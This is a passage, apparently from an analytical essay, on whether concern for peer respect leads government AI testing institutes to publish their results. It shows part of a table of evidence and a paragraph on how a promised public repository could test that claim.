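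| An institute withholds a result, loses its leading role in the next joint test, and then publishes | Nothing else changed between the loss and the publication | Journalists or the company were about to reveal the result |
| Staff at the American centre object to a new limit on British access | They object before British ministers do, and mention what they owe their colleagues | They need British results for their own work |

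The public repository promised in Paris would make some of this easier to study, because it should show who published what and when. It could also provide evidence against the claim. If an institute repeatedly kept quiet about findings that its peers had published, and those peers still invited it to lead tests and draft guidance, their respect would not depend on candour, and wanting to keep that respect would give nobody a reason to publish.
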